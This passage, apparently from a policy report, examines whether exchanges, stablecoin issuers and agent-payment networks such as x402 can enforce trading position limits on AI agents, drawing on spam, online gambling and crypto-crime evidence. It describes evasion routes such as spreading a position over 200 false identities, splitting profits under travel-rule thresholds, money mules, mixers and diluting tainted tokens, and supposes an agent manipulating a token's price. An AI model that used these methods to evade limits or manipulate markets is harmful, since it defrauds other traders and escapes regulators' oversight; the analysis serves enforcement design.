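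It is hard to establish how much enforcement at payment points could achieve. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports two payment totals for the same 30 days, $24 million and about $3 million. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment on the Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. They excluded payments that a wallet made to itself or that circulated within a closed group, then looked for payments to services they could name. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, used data from the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs to estimate how much of the spending came from AI agents and how much from ordinary scripts.

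| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| All x402 payments on Base (Ling and colleagues) | $44.1 million |
| Payments left after removing closed loops | $20.3 million |
| Payments that demonstrably reached a named service | $187,861 |
| Likely purchases on three blockchains since May 2025 (Hodge) | $25.6 million |
| Likely purchases by AI agents | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

Hodge's test classifies a payer as a script if it always pays the same price. Hodge acknowledges that the test may therefore miss agents that use a single service.

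Most of the goods sell for small amounts. According to a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, sellers offer browser sessions, generated images and web scraping at a cent per query. Of the 811 recipients that Ling and colleagues found in the main catalogue for Base, only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

Payments to named services come to about $20,000 a month. An agent spending $100,000 a month on them would be buying five times as much as all their known customers combined. If the $20.3 million were all genuine, the market would be about $2.2 million a month and the agent's spending would hardly stand out. But nobody has identified who received most of that money. For now, an agent can probably cover its running costs through x402, but a large trader couldn't spend its profits there.

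An agent has other options. Some hosting companies take cryptocurrency directly. Mao and colleagues also describe a rival protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, that lets an agent deposit money once and then pay as it uses a service. Sales could also grow quickly if large cloud companies joined.

The sellers still need ordinary money to pay for staff and electricity, so they need an off-ramp even if the agent doesn't. An exchange that converts a seller's tokens can identify the seller and ask which wallets paid. The agent also depends on the stablecoin issuer. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value were in USDC, a stablecoin that the American company Circle issues and can freeze. An agent could keep its savings in bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would need USDC to buy from most of these sellers.

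### What happened with spam and gambling

The best evidence that few services provide bank money comes from research on spam. In 2010, computer scientists bought medicines, software and imitation watches from websites that spammers had advertised. For 76 purchases, they could trace the bank that handled the seller's card payments. Only 13 banks handled these payments, and three of them served over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

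Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a new server was available at once, but a new merchant account took days or weeks and often required a deposit. The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but all but one of the banks they moved to were already on the list.

This showed where pressure could be applied but didn't test its effects. When Microsoft and other brand owners later made test purchases and complained through the card networks, banks closed merchants' accounts and several sellers of pirated software shut down. Online pharmacies adapted better. Some screened their buyers to keep investigators out, and others found new banks at a higher price.

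The American ban on payments for online gambling is a longer test. A 2006 law made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and regulators required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking those payments. PartyGaming, which earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the United States, left the American market almost immediately. Two rivals, PokerStars and Full Tilt, stayed and took many of its players.

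In April 2011, prosecutors charged the founders of three poker sites with disguising players' deposits as purchases from invented online shops for goods such as jewellery and golf balls. When banks noticed, the sites allegedly offered to invest in small, struggling banks if they would process the payments. One bank in Utah received about $10 million. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

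The payment ban therefore drove out the most cautious company first and left its customers to companies willing to take more risk. Payment controls clearly made the business harder, but removing the remaining companies took nearly five years and a criminal case.

Both cases were easier than trading in one respect, because a bank that knew it was paying an unlicensed pharmacy or a poker site also knew what was wrong with the payment. A bank can't tell from a trading profit whether the trader exceeded a position limit.

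### Where criminals cash out crypto

BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) traces criminal money to the first service the security firm can identify. The table covers Tron, a blockchain popular for cheap stablecoin transfers.

| Source of the money | Share reaching exchanges | Largest single exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 80% | HTX, 26% |
| Terrorist financing | 77% | Binance, 28% |
| Drug trafficking | 77% | Binance, 30% |
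| Human trafficking | 61% | OKX, 24% |
| Hacks, apart from North Korea's Lazarus Group | 7% | OKX, 4% |

The three largest exchanges received 62 per cent of the scam money, a high concentration but well below the 95 per cent that passed through the spammers' top three banks.

Hackers mostly sent their money through bridges, which move tokens to other blockchains. On Ethereum, only 10 per cent of scam money went straight to an ordinary exchange, while 31 per cent went to decentralised exchanges and 20 per cent to mixers, which pool many users' tokens to hide where they came from. BlockSec argues that such money usually reaches an ordinary exchange later. This is plausible, but the Ethereum figures don't show it because the tracing stops at the first service.

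An exchange may not be the last step either, because the account that receives the tokens could belong to an informal broker who pays the criminal in cash. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language laundering networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* lists those networks' methods, which include money mules (people who lend their bank accounts), informal brokers, gambling sites and a market in discounted illicit stablecoins known as "Black U".

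Asia Times reports that these networks grew as launderers used exchanges less, potentially because exchanges can freeze funds. It adds that inflows to the networks have grown 7,325 times faster than inflows to exchanges since 2020. That number mostly reflects how small the networks were in 2020, but the shift is consistent with what happened with gambling.

The controls still have some use after displacement, because brokers charge for the risk. Suppose tainted stablecoins sell at a 10 per cent discount. A trader who made $500,000 on a $5 million position would lose $50,000 if only the profit had to be sold at that discount. If the whole $5.5 million were tainted, the trader would lose $550,000, which is more than the profit.

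### Who has to know the recipient

Off-ramps that follow the rules can usually identify their own customers, but they have more trouble identifying the other party to a transfer. The travel rule, one of FATF's standards against money laundering, addresses this by requiring exchanges and other financial firms to collect the sender's and recipient's names and send them with the transfer. FATF lets countries exempt transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros from the full requirements.

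The American threshold is $3,000. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering it to $250 for cross-border transfers and explicitly covering cryptocurrency in the rule. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency has withdrawn the plan. A trader who split a $500,000 profit evenly among 200 accounts would have $2,500 in each, so every transfer would fall below the $3,000 threshold.

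The travel rule works between two firms, so it doesn't fit self-custodied wallets. The European Union has gone further than the United States in dealing with them. Since December 2024, EU crypto firms have had to send names with transfers of any size. If a customer moves more than 1,000 euros to or from a self-custodied wallet, the firm must also check whether the customer controls that wallet, for example by asking for a message signed with its key. An agent that holds the key can sign the message in a fraction of a second, but the signature doesn't show who directs the agent or how many other wallets it runs.

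Since July 2026, firms have generally needed an EU licence to offer crypto services in the EU. From July 2027, they must not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide transactions. People can still hold and trade tokens in their own wallets.

The GENIUS Act of July 2025, the main American law on stablecoins, treats issuers as financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties. It also requires them to be able to freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. The Act will take effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest (Chapman and Cutler, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, has issued final rules on reserves, redemption and custody that start the same day. It left money laundering and sanctions to separate rules (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

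FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, proposed such rules in spring 2026. The proposal separates the primary market, where customers buy stablecoins from the issuer or redeem them, from the secondary market, where holders transfer them to one another (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, issuers would have to follow the travel rule and report suspicious primary-market transactions. These duties would begin a year after the rule becomes final, so the Act will take effect first.

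According to Sidley, issuers would not have to monitor the secondary market or report suspicious transfers there, but their duties to block and freeze would still apply. A second proposal, in June, would similarly require issuers to identify only their direct customers, because the agencies consider it unfeasible to check every holder (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*).

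If an agent receives USDC from a stranger on a decentralised exchange, these proposals would not require Circle to find out who runs the agent or look for suspicious trades. Circle would have to freeze the agent's tokens if it received a lawful order, but someone else would have to notice the problem first.

Exchanges may have to do more of that work. An August Treasury proposal would extend liability under the Act to them, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026).

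### Connecting a payment to a broken limit

Enforcement at the off-ramp is the weakest part of the argument for position limits. Tracing firms keep lists of wallets linked to hacks, scams and sanctions. A wallet that held too many oil contracts would not normally be on such a list. The off-ramp could not recognise the breach itself, because it has neither the trader's positions on every exchange nor evidence of which wallets belong together.

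If a decentralised exchange limits each wallet to 1,000 contracts, that limit is the exchange's own rule. Using five wallets to get around it may not break any law, depending on the contract and the country, and in that case a bank would have little basis for refusing the money.

*An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proposes that off-ramps score tokens from 0 to 100 based on their history and refuse any that score below a threshold. The strictest version would accept only tokens that had always stayed in wallets whose owners had passed identity checks. The most permissive would refuse only tokens linked to wallets on a "deny list".

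The method works better for bitcoin, where each payment refers back to earlier ones, than for stablecoins, which become indistinguishable once they enter the same wallet. Suppose a wallet receives $40,000 from clean sources and $10,000 from a wallet on the deny list. If the score were simply the percentage of clean money, it would be 80. With a threshold of 80, the trader could cash out all $50,000, and could repeat this with more clean money.

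A score also depends on someone adding the right wallets to the list in time. Shen and colleagues found that disposable wallets weakened Polymarket's blacklist, and a deny list has the same problem.

Off-ramps can help expose a trader who has spread a position over 200 accounts, because the trader probably wants the profit in one place. If 200 unrelated people send money to the same bank account within a week, the bank has good reason to ask why. The trader can avoid this by leaving the money in 200 mules' bank accounts, but then has to trust and pay the mules.

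For position limits, the most practical arrangement would be for the trading venue or the regulator to identify the linked wallets, obtain an order if the law required one, and send the list to exchanges and issuers. The exchanges and issuers would then enforce the venue's or regulator's finding at the off-ramp.

### Whether the firms will act

Stablecoin issuers already freeze funds on a large scale. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can blacklist a wallet so that its USDT can't move, then destroy the frozen tokens and issue the same amount to police or victims. BlockSec counted 4,163 wallets that Tether blacklisted in 2025, holding about $1.26 billion. Tether later destroyed $698 million of this.

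Three-quarters of the frozen money was in 275 wallets, each with more than $1 million. About 1,400 wallets, a third of the total, held no USDT. Some of their owners had presumably moved the money before the freeze, though freezing an empty wallet can still stop people from using it again. The $1.26 billion is about 1.5 per cent of the $82 billion that Chainalysis counted as laundered that year, though the $82 billion includes other tokens.

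BlockSec lists three usual reasons issuers freeze a wallet: a request from law enforcement, a match with the American sanctions list, or an investigation that links the wallet to a hack, scam or terrorist financing. Exceeding a position limit is not among them, and issuers probably wouldn't freeze a wallet for that without an order.

Exchanges have mixed incentives, since they earn fees from the customers they are supposed to report. In 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to US charges that included failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and it agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The company has since claimed large improvements. *Tracing firms say Binance’s clean-up claims left out key crime stats*, by the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the firms whose data Binance used dispute its account. Binance told the ICIJ it was open to including more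 categories of crime in future reviews.

There is better evidence that many crypto firms do file reports. CRF's *Crypto-asset misuse in financial crime* (2026) analysed reports of suspicious transactions sent to CRF, Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit, and found that crypto firms had filed most of them. Luxembourg is home to several large crypto firms, so other countries may see a different pattern. The number of reports is also weak evidence of how many suspicious customers the firms missed.

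Agent-payment networks are a less certain place to intervene. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator dominated x402 on each of the two blockchains they studied. A dominant facilitator could refuse payments from a listed wallet, but Base alone had 30 facilitators, and an agent could switch far more easily than a spammer could find a bank. Cards offer more control because a bank issues each one. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes agents that already buy computing for businesses, and the issuing bank could trace such a purchase to its customer.

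### Too late to stop a position

Off-ramps can block money only as it leaves the market, while position limits are meant to work before that. Suppose an agent builds a large position in a small token on Monday, pushes up the price on Wednesday, sells on Thursday and asks an exchange for dollars on Friday. Even if the exchange freezes everything, other traders have already bought at the inflated price. Confiscated money might compensate some of them. But if the agent had pushed up the price of a raw material instead, a factory might have stopped production because it couldn't afford to buy any, and confiscating the money wouldn't restore the lost production time.

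In principle, a stablecoin issuer could intervene earlier by freezing the deposit behind the position. But many exchanges on a blockchain keep all their customers' deposits in one shared program. Freezing it would trap everyone's money and might force other traders to close their positions at bad prices. A freeze on one wallet is useful before the owner deposits the tokens or after the owner withdraws them.

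Off-ramps are better at deterrence. Take the trader with 200 false identities, which cost $20,000 in total, a $5 million position and an expected profit of $500,000. If the authorities confiscated only the profit, the scheme would still pay on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 96 per cent. If they took the $5 million as well, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough:

(1 − q) × $500,000 − q × $5,000,000 − $20,000 = 0, so q ≈ 8.7 per cent

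The result depends heavily on what a court allows. A temporary freeze only delays the trader's access to the money. Confiscating the whole stake would be extreme for someone who accidentally exceeded a limit, but easier to justify against a trader who used 200 false identities, since that involves fraud.

The prospect of a freeze deters an agent only if the agent or its principal takes it into account. A principal has an obvious reason to, but an agent told only to increase the number of tokens in a wallet may ignore the risk that nobody will ever be able to spend them.

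### Mistakes, privacy and flight

Even an accurate system would stop many innocent people. Suppose an exchange handles a million withdrawals a month, of which 1,000 come from illegal trading. Its software detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The software would flag 900 withdrawals from illegal trading and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

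The deny list can also block innocent users, because nobody can refuse an incoming token. After the United States sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, someone used it to send small amounts of ether to celebrities' wallets. A rule that rejected any wallet linked to the mixer would have blocked those celebrities. An agent that trades with thousands of strangers is likely to receive tainted tokens eventually, even if its principal is honest.

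Losing an account can hurt a customer more than losing a trade, particularly if wages and rent pass through it. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have been reported as suspicious, so a customer may be unable to correct a mistaken report. Banks also have an incentive to close accounts too readily, because a fine can cost them more than losing one customer. Critics accused the US Department of Justice of pressing banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses, such as payday lenders, through Operation Choke Point, which ran from 2013 to 2017. In August 2025, the president ordered regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

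The usual reply is that an exchange should ask questions about a flagged withdrawal before closing the account. This would help with most of the 9,990 innocent withdrawals, especially if the exchange held only the disputed amount, set a deadline for its decision and had a person hear appeals. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a user who receives tainted tokens can reasonably plead ignorance today, but less so if cheap services let anyone check a wallet first. An agent could run that check before every trade, which would be tedious for a human.

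Privacy is harder to protect. Once an exchange links a name to a wallet, anyone with access to its records can follow that person's past and future payments on the public blockchain. In 2025, criminals bribed Coinbase support staff and obtained data on nearly 70,000 customers. Collecting names for every small transfer would make such thefts more damaging. A better compromise may be to ask for the history only when a withdrawal is large or a regulator has listed a wallet.

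Strict off-ramps also give traders a reason to go elsewhere. The spammers' main banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, far from most of their customers. Tokens can move faster than merchant accounts. BlockSec reports about $70 billion of transactions in 2025 using A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble and reportedly designed to avoid sanctions. An American order to freeze USDC does not affect A7A5.

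Governments can respond by limiting access to their own markets. From July 2028, exchanges and similar firms may offer stablecoins to people in the United States only if the issuer is permitted or is a foreign issuer that meets certain conditions, according to Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*. Foreign off-ramps that want to pay out dollars also need a bank with access to the American financial system, and the United States can threaten to cut that bank off. The United States therefore has considerable influence over dollar payments anywhere, but much less over traders who accept roubles or agents that can buy what they need without either currency.
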